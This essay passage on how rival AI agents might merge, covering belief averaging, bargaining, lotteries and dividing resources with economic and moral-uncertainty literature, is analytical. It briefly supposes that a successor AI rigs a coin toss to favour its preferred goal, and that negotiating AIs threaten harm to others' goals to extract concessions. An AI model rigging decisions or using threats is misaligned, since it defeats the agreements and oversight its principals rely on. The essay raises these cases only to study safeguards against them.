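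Mongin shows that, in the standard theory of decisions under uncertainty, two people have infinitely many spurious agreements if their beliefs differ and they rank at least one pair of outcomes in opposite ways. A successor that respects all of these agreements can't be an ordinary agent. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) and Mongin (1995) proved versions of the impossibility theorem behind this. Roughly, if a group's members differ in both beliefs and goals, an expected-utility maximiser that follows all their unanimous strict preferences has to copy one member's beliefs or one member's goals. Critch's machine avoids copying anyone because it has no single set of beliefs about the world. This fits Dai's suspicion that merging AIs may need a successor that is irrational by textbook standards.

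Gilboa and colleagues keep the ordinary successor but weaken the unanimity requirement, so that society must follow a unanimous judgement only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes involved. They prove that this condition holds exactly when society's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions and its beliefs are a weighted average of their beliefs. Dai's AIs refused to build this kind of successor. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* derives the same weighted sum and average by counting unanimity only under beliefs that society can consider reasonable.

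### When an average is worse than either opinion

Averaging beliefs has its own problem, which Mongin illustrates with an urn in which one ball in a hundred is white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer then asks each of them how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls (zero or two) between them.

Someone who has drawn a white ball will think the other person probably drew a black one, and will answer 1%. If both people answer 1%, their average is also 1%. But the observer can work out from these answers that both people drew white balls, so the number is certainly even and the correct probability is 100%.

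*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a related objection, that the weaker unanimity condition can bind society to a preference everyone would give up after pooling their private information. In the urn example, both people give the same probability, so the condition applies, and society has to bet against something certain to be true. A planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition would also know enough to pool their information.

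The urn example is a reason for agents to talk before they merge. If the two people hear each other's answers, each can work out that the other drew a white ball, and both change their answer to 100%. Averaging then does no harm because their answers are the same.

Kurata and Nakamura (2025) argue in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* that unanimity can be spurious even when everyone has the same beliefs, if those beliefs are imprecise. They study people who have a range of probabilities in mind and can't always say which option they prefer. For example, if Alice and Bob both thought the chance of red could be anything from 10% to 90%, neither could rule out that the bet was better than half a cake. But it would be better for Alice only if red was likely, and for Bob only if green was.

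### Looking for one belief that would justify the deal

Many trades between people who hold different beliefs are sensible. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test to separate sensible trades from bets. A trade passes if everyone it affects prefers it under their own beliefs, and if there is some single belief under which all of them would prefer it. Nobody has to hold that belief.

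In one example, Ann and Bill each stake $1 on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann thinks the chance is two thirds and Bill thinks it is one third, so each expects to end up with $1.33. The equations are the same as for two people who swap an apple for a banana because one prefers apples and the other bananas. But the bet fails the test that the swap passes, because Ann and Bill can't both be right about oil, whereas tastes can't be mistaken.

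In another example, Agnes thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of making $10 million, but she doesn't want to risk the $1 million it needs. Barry thinks the chance is only 30%, but he can afford the risk and will put up the money for half the profit. The deal passes the test despite their disagreement, because both would still want it if they shared Agnes's belief or Barry's.

Alice and Bob's bet fails when the alternative is half a cake each. Gilboa and colleagues prove that any pure bet over money also fails if the people betting would otherwise have a guaranteed amount and don't enjoy risk for its own sake. The sensor bet is a lottery for the cake in which both players overrate their chances. If they both thought the tints equally likely, the bet would be worth 15 to each, the same as a coin toss.

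The test can be too lenient, because it may rely on a shared belief that all the parties reject. Suppose Abigail and Bart have 2 units of income each and could put them into a joint investment. It might pay 3 to Abigail and nothing to Bart, 3 to Bart and nothing to Abigail, or 4 to each. Abigail is certain of the first result and Bart of the second. The investment passes the test because both would want it if the three results were equally likely, even though both are sure they won't get 4 each. Gilboa and colleagues defend this by arguing that if at least one person is wrong, everyone might be. They admit that adding a fanciful result in which everybody is blissfully happy could make almost any bet pass.

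If a successor averages two parties' beliefs and maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, no available plan beats its choice for both parties under both sets of beliefs. A plan's expected utility under the averaged beliefs is the average of its expected utilities under each set. A plan that was better for both parties under both sets would therefore have a higher weighted sum, and the successor would have ranked it above its actual choice. So averaging beliefs can leave both parties worse off by their own beliefs only if at least one party's gain from the alternative plan disappears when judged by the other party's beliefs.

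### The case for letting them bet

Mongin argues only that unanimity isn't a good reason to build the bridge, not that it should stay unbuilt. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler likewise argue only that unanimity isn't a good reason to go ahead with the duel, not that anyone should stop it. They also all write about a government or an outside observer deciding for other people, whereas a merger needs the parties' own consent. In the safe example, each AI can get an expected 0.7 by staying apart, and telling it that its confidence is unjustified won't make it agree to merge. Alice and Bob may be easier to satisfy. If each would get less than 20 without the robot, both would accept a robot that always halves the cake, even though both would rather have the bet.

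Mongin also extends his argument to cases without any uncertainty, where it seems to prove too much. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Some citizens welcome the first effect and dislike the second, others feel the reverse, and both groups want the bridge on balance. Mongin thinks this unanimity also carries no weight. By that standard, Clip and Tack's agreement to turn the steel into paperclips and the brass into thumbtacks would carry no weight either, since each wants only one of the products. A merger between rivals almost always rests on opposite reasons like these. Mongin's argument is much more convincing when the parties disagree about facts.

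Another reply is that nobody knows in advance which party is wrong. An averaged belief is one that neither party holds, and it may discard what one of them knows. If the first AI really has a 90% chance of opening the safe, trying its guess alone is worth 0.7, and the averaging successor misses this. The reply doesn't justify the bet on the cake, though, because halving the cake gives the higher total whatever the true chance of red.

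How much the parties should bet also depends on why they disagree. Critch assumes that each player knows the other's beliefs and doesn't want to revise their own in response. Under that assumption, a 1976 theorem of Robert Aumann's implies that two people with the same prior can't disagree, so any remaining difference must come from their priors. If Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't, she should want to learn it before she bets her share of the cake. Critch suggests that she might even give up some of her weight in exchange for the information. If the exchange gives them the same beliefs, a fixed weighted sum is again enough to rule out a loss for both.

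The parties may also be acting for others. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler find the case for restricting bets most compelling for institutions that manage other people's money, such as retirement funds. Critch's main example of players who might share a machine is two nations. If a nation's predictions failed, most of the people who bore the loss would have had no part in choosing the bet.

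## Choosing between goals by lottery

Alice and Bob both wanted to bet on the sensor because each was sure of winning. A lottery can also attract two parties who differ only in their goals, because it gives each a known chance of getting all it wants.

Clip and Tack could merge by lottery. They would agree on the odds, make a draw they both trust, and build a successor with the winner's goal. The successor would then control all 100 tonnes of metal and wouldn't need a blended utility function.

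Both machines prefer the lottery to a war if the lottery gives Clip between a 48% and a 68% chance of winning. To agree on odds in this range, they could use the *multimatum*, a procedure that Echenique and Núñez designed to lead two parties to a compromise. One party offers a set of policies. The other either picks one or replies with its own set, which must be at least as large, and the first party must then pick from that second set.

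Suppose Clip starts by offering every chance from 60% to 68%. Tack can reply with every chance from 48% to 56%, and Clip will pick 56%. If Clip offers the more generous range of 56% to 68%, Tack picks 56%. Clip does best by offering 58% to 68%, which gives it a 58% chance. The Nash solution also gives Clip 58 crates and Tack 42.

For the draw itself, each machine could secretly choose a whole number from 0 to 99. After both have locked in their choices, they reveal the numbers, add them and keep the last two digits. Clip wins if the result is below 58. If either machine chooses its number at random, the result is random whatever the other does, so neither has to trust the other's choice. (Whether the loser then hands over its metal is a separate problem.)

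### How a draw fills the gaps

Allowing lotteries between plans makes the feasible set convex. John Nash relied on this in his 1950 model of bargaining, where he assumed that if two deals are possible, so is any lottery between them. The coin toss that beat the (4, 4) compromise was one such lottery.

The Nash rule picks the option with the largest product of the parties' gains, and it might not give a single answer if lotteries aren't allowed. Suppose the only plans are worth (8, 2) and (2, 8), and each party gets nothing if they don't agree. Both plans have a product of 16, so the rule can't choose between them. A fair coin toss between them has an expected value of (5, 5), which gives a product of 25, higher than any other lottery between the two plans.

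The best draw is sometimes between one party's favourite plan and a compromise. Suppose Clip and Tack have three plans, worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6), and Clip is in a strong enough position to demand an expected utility of 8. An 80-20 draw between the two extremes gives them (8, 2). A fair coin toss between Clip's favourite and the compromise gives them (8, 3), which is better for Tack and no worse for Clip. Two parties can reach any efficient point with a draw between at most two plans, but they may pick the wrong plans if they consider only their two original goals.

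### Drawing the weights

A lottery can also achieve, on average, an outcome that the weighted sum can't single out, such as (58, 42) on Clip and Tack's straight frontier. One way to merge AIs is to bargain over the odds of a lottery that then picks the weights. If the lottery has a 58% chance of picking weights of 0.6 on paperclips and 0.4 on thumbtacks, and a 42% chance of picking the reverse, the machines expect 58 crates of paperclips and 42 of thumbtacks.

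A fuller version of the recipe reaches every efficient point on the frontier.

| Part of the frontier | How to reach it |
|---|---|
| A corner, or a point on a curved stretch | Give the successor fixed weights |
| The end of a flat stretch | Use the weights at which the whole stretch ties, and add a rule for breaking the tie |
| A point inside a flat stretch | Draw lots between successors built in the other two ways |

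The tie-breaking rule matters where a flat stretch runs smoothly into a curve. Suppose each machine values its output at 1 per crate up to 60 crates, and each further crate is worth gradually less. With equal weights, every full division that gives Clip between 40 and 60 crates has the same total value. If Clip's weight is even slightly larger than Tack's, the successor gives Clip more than 60. So no weights alone single out the division that gives Clip 60 and Tack 40, but equal weights produce it if the successor breaks ties in Clip's favour.

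If there are only finitely many plans, the frontier is made of straight lines that meet at corners. Each corner is the unique optimum for some set of weights, and lotteries between corners can reach every other point on the frontier, so the parties don't need tie-breaking rules.

### A draw that may never happen

In January 2010, a proposal on LessWrong used a lottery as the fallback if negotiation fails. The proposal was for designers who want an AI to represent a group of people. Adding up the people's utilities would require comparing one person's utility with another's, so the designers instead build one AI for each person, with that person's utility function. They set a date on which a random draw will give one of these AIs control of everything. Until then, the AIs can negotiate, and the designers help them enforce any agreement they reach.

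When the pile is half steel, which is better for paperclips, and half brass, which is better for thumbtacks, the winner of a fair draw uses all of it and makes 75 crates, so Clip and Tack each expect 37.5. Before the draw, they can agree to make the steel into paperclips and the brass into thumbtacks, which gives each of them 50 crates. The winner has to carry out the agreement, so it doesn't matter who wins. Dai's two AIs each need 60% of the universe, so no agreement would be preferable to a fair draw for both of them, and their draw would go ahead.

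The fallback gives the parties a disagreement point without a war or a choice of units. They still need a bargaining rule to choose among the agreements that beat the lottery.

One objection was that powerful people would never accept equal odds. The draw can use unequal odds instead, but then somebody has to set them. Another objection was that people could exaggerate what they want. Someone who wants 6 units of some good could build an AI whose goal is to make 12, but which will settle for 6 in return for concessions on something else. This is a risk in most bargaining. The draw may discourage it a little, because if the talks fail and this AI wins the draw, it will make 12 units when its builder wanted only 6.

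Threats are more worrying, because an AI could threaten to do something terrible to the others' goals unless they give way. One suggested remedy was to set the minimum of each AI's utility function at the value of the fallback lottery, so that no threatened outcome could count as worse than the lottery.

This remedy can backfire if the floor applies to each final outcome. In the steel and brass example, Clip would then count losing the draw as worth 37.5 crates instead of none. It would value the draw at ½ × 75 + ½ × 37.5 = 56.25 crates and reject the agreement that gives it 50. To avoid this, the floor has to apply to the expected utility of a whole arrangement. Clip then values the draw at 37.5 crates and prefers the agreement. But it would be indifferent between the draw and any disaster, so it would have no reason to help prevent one.

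### Whether a rational agent can want a coin toss

Dai suspected that his two AIs would need a successor that is irrational by textbook standards, because an ordinary expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results.

The simplest reply to Dai's practical worry is that the AIs can toss the coin before they merge. Both give up control of their resources, and a successor is built only after the coin lands. It then pursues the winning goal like any other expected-utility maximiser. The two original AIs also act rationally, since the toss offers each a better chance than a war. Only the pair, considered as a single agent, prefers the toss to both results, and the merger doesn't require the pair to be a single agent. This seems to answer the worry, at least when one draw can settle everything.

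Another reply is to include the result of the coin flip in the description of each outcome. The parties could build a successor that values paperclips if the coin lands heads and staples if it lands tails. This successor has an ordinary utility function, since "paperclips after heads" and "paperclips after tails" count as different outcomes.

But this successor may care how the coin lands. If it has a 95% chance of success with paperclips (heads) and a 94% chance with staples (tails), it would prefer heads and would rig the toss if it could. The parties would have to prevent this, most easily by tossing the coin before they switch the successor on.

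### Atlanta, Boston or California

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant accepts that some agents prefer a lottery to any of its outcomes, and concludes that the usual definition of rationality is too strict. He rejects the independence axiom, under which mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third can't change which of the two is better.

His example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are choosing where to live for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if these were the only options they would move to Boston. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job offer in California. He would like California far more than either city, and Alice would like it about as much as Boston. They agree to go to California if the offer comes. Since Bob has such a good chance of getting California, they also agree to go to Atlanta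 if the offer doesn't come.

Garrabrant ranks prospects by a geometric average of the expected utilities. For two people with equal weight, this gives the same ranking as the Nash product of their expected utilities. The table uses utilities invented to fit his story.

| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Boston | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
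| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.4 | 8.2 | 10.6 | 19.68 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.8 | 10.8 | 17.6 |

Boston has a higher product than Atlanta when California isn't an option, but Atlanta gives the higher product as the second choice when California is an option. This violates independence, because the chance of California is the same in both of the last two plans. The sum satisfies independence and is higher for Boston in both cases.

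The standard argument for independence is that someone could exploit a couple who violate it. Alice and Bob pick Atlanta as their second choice, and then Bob doesn't get the job. They now prefer Boston to Atlanta, so a trickster can charge them a penny to switch. They end up in Boston with a penny less than if they had planned to go there from the start.

Garrabrant answers that they wouldn't pay. They chose a policy for all the ways things could turn out, and they stick to it. Atlanta was Alice's compensation for the likelier case, in which Bob would have got California. He calls the couple *updateless* because they learn that California is impossible but don't choose again as if it had never been possible.

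A critic objected that Bob still wants to live in Boston, and that the couple could do better with insurance. In the table, moving from Atlanta to Boston raises Bob's utility by 3 and lowers Alice's by 2. If Bob could transfer 2.5 units of utility to her, both would be better off in Boston. Garrabrant agreed that they should maximise the sum of their utilities if they could make such transfers at a fixed rate. He chose an example as large as where to spend their lives because nobody could easily compensate Alice for the move.

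The couple could also include the job offer in their description of each outcome, as the successor did with the coin. They would then have a single utility function that ranks Boston above Atlanta in general but below it after Bob fails to get the job, which would make them ordinary expected-utility maximisers. But almost any behaviour can satisfy the axiom if the description of an outcome can include whatever happened before it.

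Another critic thought it misleading to call any of this a preference, since a couple can adopt a fair decision rule without becoming an agent with preferences of its own. Garrabrant replied by asking why Bob should count as having preferences if the couple doesn't. Garrabrant thinks a single person may also have to be fair to several competing desires.

The dispute matters most for a merger when the parties can't settle everything with one draw. If Tack gives way in the cases that seem likely in return for priority in a rare one, it needs a successor that will still honour the bargain when the rare case arrives. A successor that recalculates the Nash product then would ignore what Tack gave up. The parties could instead write down the whole policy in advance, but only for cases they have thought of.

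### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

Economists had a similar argument decades earlier. Harsanyi's theorem requires both individual and social preferences to obey the independence axiom. In 1967, Peter Diamond accepted it for individuals but rejected it for society, because he thought society could reasonably care about how it makes a choice as well as the result.

In Diamond's example of the indivisible prize, suppose society is indifferent between giving it to Ann and giving it to Bob, and a coin toss would give it to Ann on heads and Bob on tails. By independence, replacing "Bob wins on tails" with "Ann wins on tails" makes the prospect neither better nor worse. Ann then wins either way, so society has to be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving her the prize outright. But Diamond thought the coin toss was strictly better because it gives Bob a chance.

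*Individual sense of fairness* (Karni, Salmon and Sopher, 2007) points out that every method of awarding one prize among equally deserving people is equally unfair in its result. So anyone who prefers to toss a coin must care about each person's chance of winning, not just the result.

Harsanyi's defenders can reply that a chance does Bob no good if he loses. This reply has less force in a merger, because two parties who merge by consent only need to compare what each expects to get, whereas Diamond's argument for the coin relies on a moral judgement.

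### Whether people accept lotteries

Human negotiators might reject a lottery even if it offers them good odds. Governments use lotteries to select jurors and award US green cards, but some have had to abandon them. In 2009, French-speaking Belgium began randomly allocating places at oversubscribed secondary schools. Critics called the policy the "lottery law", and it lasted only a year.

*Rituals of Reason* (Bouacida and Foucart, 2025) reports two experiments on this dislike of lotteries. The title comes from the philosopher Jon Elster, who suggested that people prefer rituals of reason to admitting that reason can't settle a question. Participants voted on how to award a bonus to half of their group, and the experimenters used whichever method won.

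In the 2021 experiment, which Bouacida and Foucart (2022) describe in a working paper with the same main title, 1,324 online workers each received $0.80, and half of them won another $1.60. One method was always a lottery, in which participants had bets on whether the digits in the next day's Washington, D.C. state lottery would be odd or even. The alternative was one of three methods that were just as unpredictable but didn't involve an explicit draw:

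- a game of rock-paper-scissors, with five moves fixed in advance and played against everyone else in the group
- a contest to guess which painting in each of five pairs one of the experimenters preferred
- an arbitrary algorithm that ranked people by the digits of a clock time.

Bouacida and Foucart (2024) report the results of the 2023 experiment, which 577 US residents completed. It had a $2 prize and left out the paintings.

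| Alternative to the lottery | Voted for the lottery in 2021 | Voted for the lottery in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 38% | 22% |
| Guessing the paintings | 40% | not offered |
| Arbitrary algorithm | 57% | 44% |

Most people preferred a game that looked like a test of skill over the lottery. Results for the arbitrary algorithm were mixed, as it was less popular than the lottery in 2021 but more popular in 2023. So people may not dislike randomness itself when the alternative looks equally meaningless.

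Overconfidence doesn't seem to explain the 2021 votes. Only about half the participants thought they would do better under the alternative than in the lottery, and their predictions didn't correlate with how well they did. Overconfidence may have mattered more in 2023, when 73% expected to win at rock-paper-scissors and only 56% expected to win the lottery. But even among people who expected to win only in the lottery, 63% voted for rock-paper-scissors.

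The experimenters also told some participants, after they had chosen their moves, that the prizes would go to the *worst* players. About as many people voted for the game as before. They may have valued playing it more than being rewarded for skill or, as Bouacida and Foucart admit, they may have missed the unusual rule.

Giving people some control made the lottery more popular. In 2021, 39% of participants voted for it when the experimenters chose their bets, and 50% did when they could choose their own, although their chance of winning was the same. A draw in which each side contributes a secret number would give human negotiators a similar sense of control.

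These participants were choosing between methods that all gave them about the same chance. People seem to see a lottery more favourably when the alternative clearly favours the other side, as it may in a merger. Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005), in *Fair Procedures*, studied *ultimatum games*, in which one player proposes how to share some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In one version, the proposer could offer an equal or an unequal split. In another, a fair lottery for the whole sum replaced the equal split. According to Grimalda, Kar and Proto (2012), in *Everyone Wants a Chance*, responders reacted to the unequal offer in virtually the same way in both versions, as if passing up a fair lottery were as unfair as passing up an equal split. They add that later experiments mostly had similar results, but that equal chances don't seem to fully substitute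 for equal outcomes.

Whether people accept a lottery's result also depends on the odds. When a computer made the proposals at random, Bolton and colleagues found that responders were more willing to accept an unequal share if the draw had been fair than if it had favoured the proposer. Grimalda and colleagues used a lottery to decide who would be the proposer, who usually gets more than 60% of the money. One player's chance of getting this role was 50%, 20%, 1% or zero. The more unequal the chances, the less willing responders were to accept a given offer. Yet a 1% chance made them significantly more willing than no chance, even though it was worth almost nothing.

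If these results carry over to larger stakes, a weak party might accept a small chance of getting its way more readily than a blend that gives it no chance. But Estache, Foucart and Georgalos (2024) warn that people who are happy to have decisions about others made by chance are much less willing to accept this for themselves. Their evidence for this reluctance is Bouacida and Foucart's own work, so it isn't independent support. A machine that maximises expected utility wouldn't be reluctant in this way unless its designers had made it so.

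Grimalda and colleagues ran some games in which players kept the same chances for all 20 rounds, and others in which the favoured player could change from round to round. Players accepted even extremely unequal chances within a round if the chances evened out over the whole game. Clip and Tack could similarly hold a separate draw for each tonne of metal instead of one draw for the whole pile. At odds of 58-42, Clip would still expect 58 tonnes, and it would get within ten tonnes of that about 95% of the time.

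## Dividing resources between goals

If the machines held a separate draw for every tonne, Clip would end up with close to the amount it expects. They could get the same result without relying on luck by splitting the metal in proportion to the agreed odds. Whether they should prefer a split to a single draw for the whole pile depends on how much each gains from more metal.

### Half for certain or a half chance of everything

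Let a machine's utility be *s*^*a*, where *s* is its share of the metal, from 0 to 1, and *a* is a fixed power. All the metal is then worth 1 and none is worth 0, so a fair coin toss for the whole pile is worth 0.5 whatever *a* is. A guaranteed half of the pile is worth 0.5^*a*.

| Power *a* | Half for certain | Half chance of everything | Guaranteed share worth as much as the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
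| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 71% |

The machine prefers the division when *a* is below 1, because each extra tonne is then worth less than the one before. When *a* is above 1, each extra tonne is worth more, so the machine would rather gamble. Fearon's assumption that neither side likes risk amounts to ruling out powers above 1.

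Drawing separately for each of the 100 tonnes has almost the same effect as dividing them. It is worth about 0.71 to a machine with *a* = 0.5 and about 0.25 to one with *a* = 2. The machine with *a* = 2 would lose half its expected utility by giving up the single draw.

When the machines have different powers, some division is better than the coin for both of them if their figures in the last column add up to less than 100%. A machine with *a* = 0.5 needs more than 25% and one with *a* = 2 needs more than 71%, so a few divisions are better for both. At 27% and 73%, for example, their utilities are 0.52 and 0.53. If the powers are 1 and 2, the figures add up to 121%, so every division leaves at least one machine worse off than with the coin.

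Thresholds are a more extreme case. Dai's AIs each need 60% of the universe, so an even division is a compromise worth nothing to any of them. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) gives another example. A flood has trapped 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. A rescuer can save all the animals in one shaft by blocking it with bricks, but doesn't have time to block both. If the rescuer puts some bricks in each, the water washes the bricks into the shafts and every animal dies.

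The rescuer can't decide between Peter Singer's view, on which a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and Shelly Kagan's, on which it counts for less (a quarter as much, in this example). Saving the giraffes is worth 10 on both views, and saving the canaries is worth 20 on Singer's view and 5 on Kagan's. Dividing the bricks is worth 0 on both views, while tossing a coin to choose a shaft is worth 15 on Singer's and 7.5 on Kagan's. Leaving both shafts open is slightly better than the coin toss, because 6 giraffes and 12 canaries would survive.

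### When the successor divides the metal by itself

If parties have diminishing returns, a blended utility function may itself divide the resources between them. If Clip's and Tack's utilities are their tonnes of metal raised to the same power, and that power is below 1, the machine with less metal always gains more from the next tonne. A successor that weights the two utilities equally therefore gives each machine half.

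At *a* = 2, the machine that already has more metal gains more from the next tonne, so the successor gives all the metal to one machine. This scores 1, compared with 0.5 for an even division.

With unequal weights, the split also depends on the power *a*. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gave Ann 69% of the cake at *a* = 0.5. The same weights give Clip 61% of the metal if both machines have *a* = 0.1 and 98% if they have *a* = 0.9. The split gets closer to 60-40 as *a* approaches 0, and it is exactly 60-40 if each machine's utility is the logarithm of its share.

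Equal weights also don't guarantee equal shares if the machines have different values of *a*. If Clip has *a* = 1 and Tack has *a* = 0.5, the successor gives Tack only 25% of the metal, because beyond that point another tonne adds more to Clip's utility than to Tack's. Tack's utility is then 0.5, the same as it would expect from a coin toss, and Clip's is 0.75. An even division would give Tack a utility of 0.71, so it has a reason to insist on that instead.

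### When one party is easily satisfied

Now suppose Clip's values are still linear, but Tack has an order for 10 crates of thumbtacks and no use for more. On a scale where filling the order is worth 1, the options compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Clip | Tack |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin for the whole pile | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Even division | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 tonnes for Tack, 90 for Clip | 0.9 | 1 |

Both machines prefer the split that guarantees Tack a small share to the coin flip. This split also Pareto-dominates the even division, because Clip gains 40 tonnes and Tack gives up only what it can't use.

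Maximizing a weighted sum produces this division for a wide range of weights. Each of the first 10 tonnes given to Tack adds 0.1 to Tack's utility, while a tonne given to Clip adds 0.01 to Clip's, so the successor gives Tack those 10 tonnes unless Clip's weight is at least ten times Tack's. When both machines had linear values, a tiny change in the weights could move the whole pile from one to the other.

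A pair like this could also divide the universe between them. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes a future in which most people have common-sense moral views and a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible. If the majority turned the Milky Way into its utopia and the utilitarians took all the other galaxies within reach, each group would get nearly everything it wanted. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay, MacAskill gives a similar example in which environmentalists keep only the Earth.

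But a party that already has enough may have no reason to give away the rest. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss George, who has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car and gets a letter from a charity that could use the money to save a child's life. He mostly believes a common-sense morality that lets him choose whether to donate, but he suspects Singer may be right that he has to. If the two views could bargain, Singer's would have nothing to offer in return for the common-sense view's share of the money, and the common-sense view would be indifferent between keeping its share and giving it up. Kaczmarek and colleagues conclude that George may donate everything or just Singer's share.

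This freedom seems reasonable for George, but in a merger it could waste metal. After an even division, Tack would have 40 tonnes that it didn't need and might leave unused. Clip should therefore ask for them in the original agreement, while Tack still wants something from Clip.

The timing of an agreement can affect how easily a party is satisfied. Many people care a great deal about having a comfortable home and a little about each additional galaxy. As MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, such people might get most of what they want from a bargain made today. If they were already very rich when bargaining began, they would already have their homes, and only the galaxies would be left to bargain over.

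### Lloyd's property rights theory

A person who is unsure which moral theory is true also has to divide her money between rival goals. Lloyd (2022), in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, imagines a banker who plans to donate most of what she earns. She has 60% *credence* (degree of belief) in a theory on which global health charities are by far the best cause, and 40% in another that favours helping future generations by fighting climate change. Lloyd thinks she should give 60% of the money to health and 40% to climate.

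The main rival approach is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*. An action's choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reasons for it according to a given theory. The banker would score each action by averaging its choiceworthiness across the theories, weighted by her credence in each. This score is a weighted sum of the theories' values, so the result can be as one-sided as a merger between Clip and Tack.

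Suppose each theory holds that a dollar does five times as much good in its favourite cause as in the other. If the banker gives *h*% of her money to health, the donation is worth 5*h* + (100 − *h*) = 100 + 4*h* on the health theory and 500 − 4*h* on the climate theory. The weighted average is

0.6 × (100 + 4*h*) + 0.4 × (500 − 4*h*) = 260 + 0.8*h*.

This rises with *h*, so the banker should give everything to health, which scores 340. The 60-40 split scores 308.

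In Lloyd's account, each moral theory has an imaginary agent who is certain that it is true. The agents start with shares of the banker's money in proportion to her credences. They can spend it, trade with each other or sign contracts about how to use it, and the banker should carry out their combined choices. Here the agents have nothing to gain from trading, so she should split her money 60-40.

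Lloyd argues by analogy with a market. People who want different things have to share scarce resources, and one solution is to give each person a fair share and let them trade. Ideally, they trade only when both gain, so nobody ends up worse off than they were with their original share. He thinks a morally uncertain person is in a similar position, because different parts of her want to use the same money in different ways.

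When agents can trade, they need a rule for setting the terms. Lloyd tentatively uses one very close to Echenique and Núñez's compromise, except that each agent compares a deal only with other efficient deals that are no worse for anyone than not trading. This rule uses only the agents' rankings, so it works even for moral theories that don't fit expected utility. Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash bargaining in their later version, and limit it to theories that specify how much better one option is than another.

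The agents' starting shares also protect risk-averse theories. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt had already considered bargaining between moral theories, and suggested a lottery as one possible fallback if the theories couldn't agree. In the banker's case, the lottery would give the health theory a 60% chance of getting all the money. If that theory's utility is the square root of its share, a guaranteed 36% of the money is worth as much to it as the lottery, because √0.36 = 0.6. It would therefore accept less than 60%, and Nash bargaining gives it only about half the money. Lloyd sees no reason why risk aversion should reduce a theory's influence. In his model, the health theory's agent owns 60% of the money from the start and doesn't have to trade any of it away.

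When a choice leaves nothing to divide, Lloyd gives each agent a chance of making the decision equal to the banker's credence in its theory. Kaczmarek and colleagues apply this to someone who could save two strangers from a runaway trolley by pushing a man called George in front of it. If this person has 10% credence in a theory that recommends pushing him, George has a 10% chance of dying. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". The three also offer a version without a lottery, in which the person takes the option that would have been most likely to win one.

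### Objections to dividing by credence

Defenders of expected choiceworthiness say people should treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, which they already handle by maximising expected utility. Lloyd replies that maximising expected utility works partly because luck evens out over many choices. Someone who bets on many rolls of a die will probably do best by maximising the average, but someone who relies on a false moral theory will make the same mistake every time. This objection weakens the analogy but doesn't refute it, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument for expected utility also covers one-off choices.

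Another objection is that the property rights theory ignores how much is at stake. Suppose the banker moves her 40% credence to a version of the climate theory on which everything matters a hundred times as much. Her average would now strongly favour climate, but under Lloyd's theory the split stays at 60-40.

Lloyd answers that two moral theories have no common scale on which one could matter a hundred times as much as the other. In his example, one theory values total happiness and the other values average happiness. If a unit of each counts equally, then quadrupling a population of 6 billion while halving its average happiness makes 12 billion times as much difference to the total theory as to the average theory. If a unit of average happiness counted for far more, the average theory would dominate in other cases, such as adding a billion people while lowering average happiness by 0.1%.

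Ignoring the stakes also has an advantage. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a charity that claims to save souls from eternal damnation by converting people to a certain religion. Under expected choiceworthiness, a donor with almost no credence in the religion might still have to give the charity everything, because according to the religion a soul is worth vastly more than a life. If the donor divides the money instead, the religion's share is no larger than the donor's credence in it.

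Some philanthropists already divide their money roughly this way. Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, has split its grants between several "worldviews", which combine moral and factual opinions. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* points out that if worldviews then negotiate with each other, the value they put on different causes will depend partly on which one bargains hardest. A funder might do better to decide directly how much it values each outcome. That seems right for a funder that can compare outcomes this way, but Clip and Tack have no shared values on which to base the comparison.

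The division also depends on which decisions the parties bargain over together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and also has $1 million to give either to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. She is torn between utilitarianism, which gives much more weight to the decision about the money, and common-sense morality, which gives much more weight to the decision about killing. If the theories bargain over both decisions together, each determines the one it gives more weight. If they bargain over each decision separately, they have nothing to exchange, and a coin toss settles each one. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that Jenny should bundle together whatever she is able to decide now. This handles her case, but they don't specify exactly which decisions count as ones a person is able to make.

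Even if these replies succeed, the theory doesn't determine what share each rival machine gets. The banker can use her credences to divide resources, but Clip and Tack need another basis, such as their odds of winning a war.

### When both sides always want more

Once Clip and Tack have divided a pile of identical metal, they have no reason to trade. Each always wants another tonne, so neither will give one up without getting at least one back. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the same problem between future groups whose values are linear in resources, especially if each group has a very specific idea of how best to use those resources.

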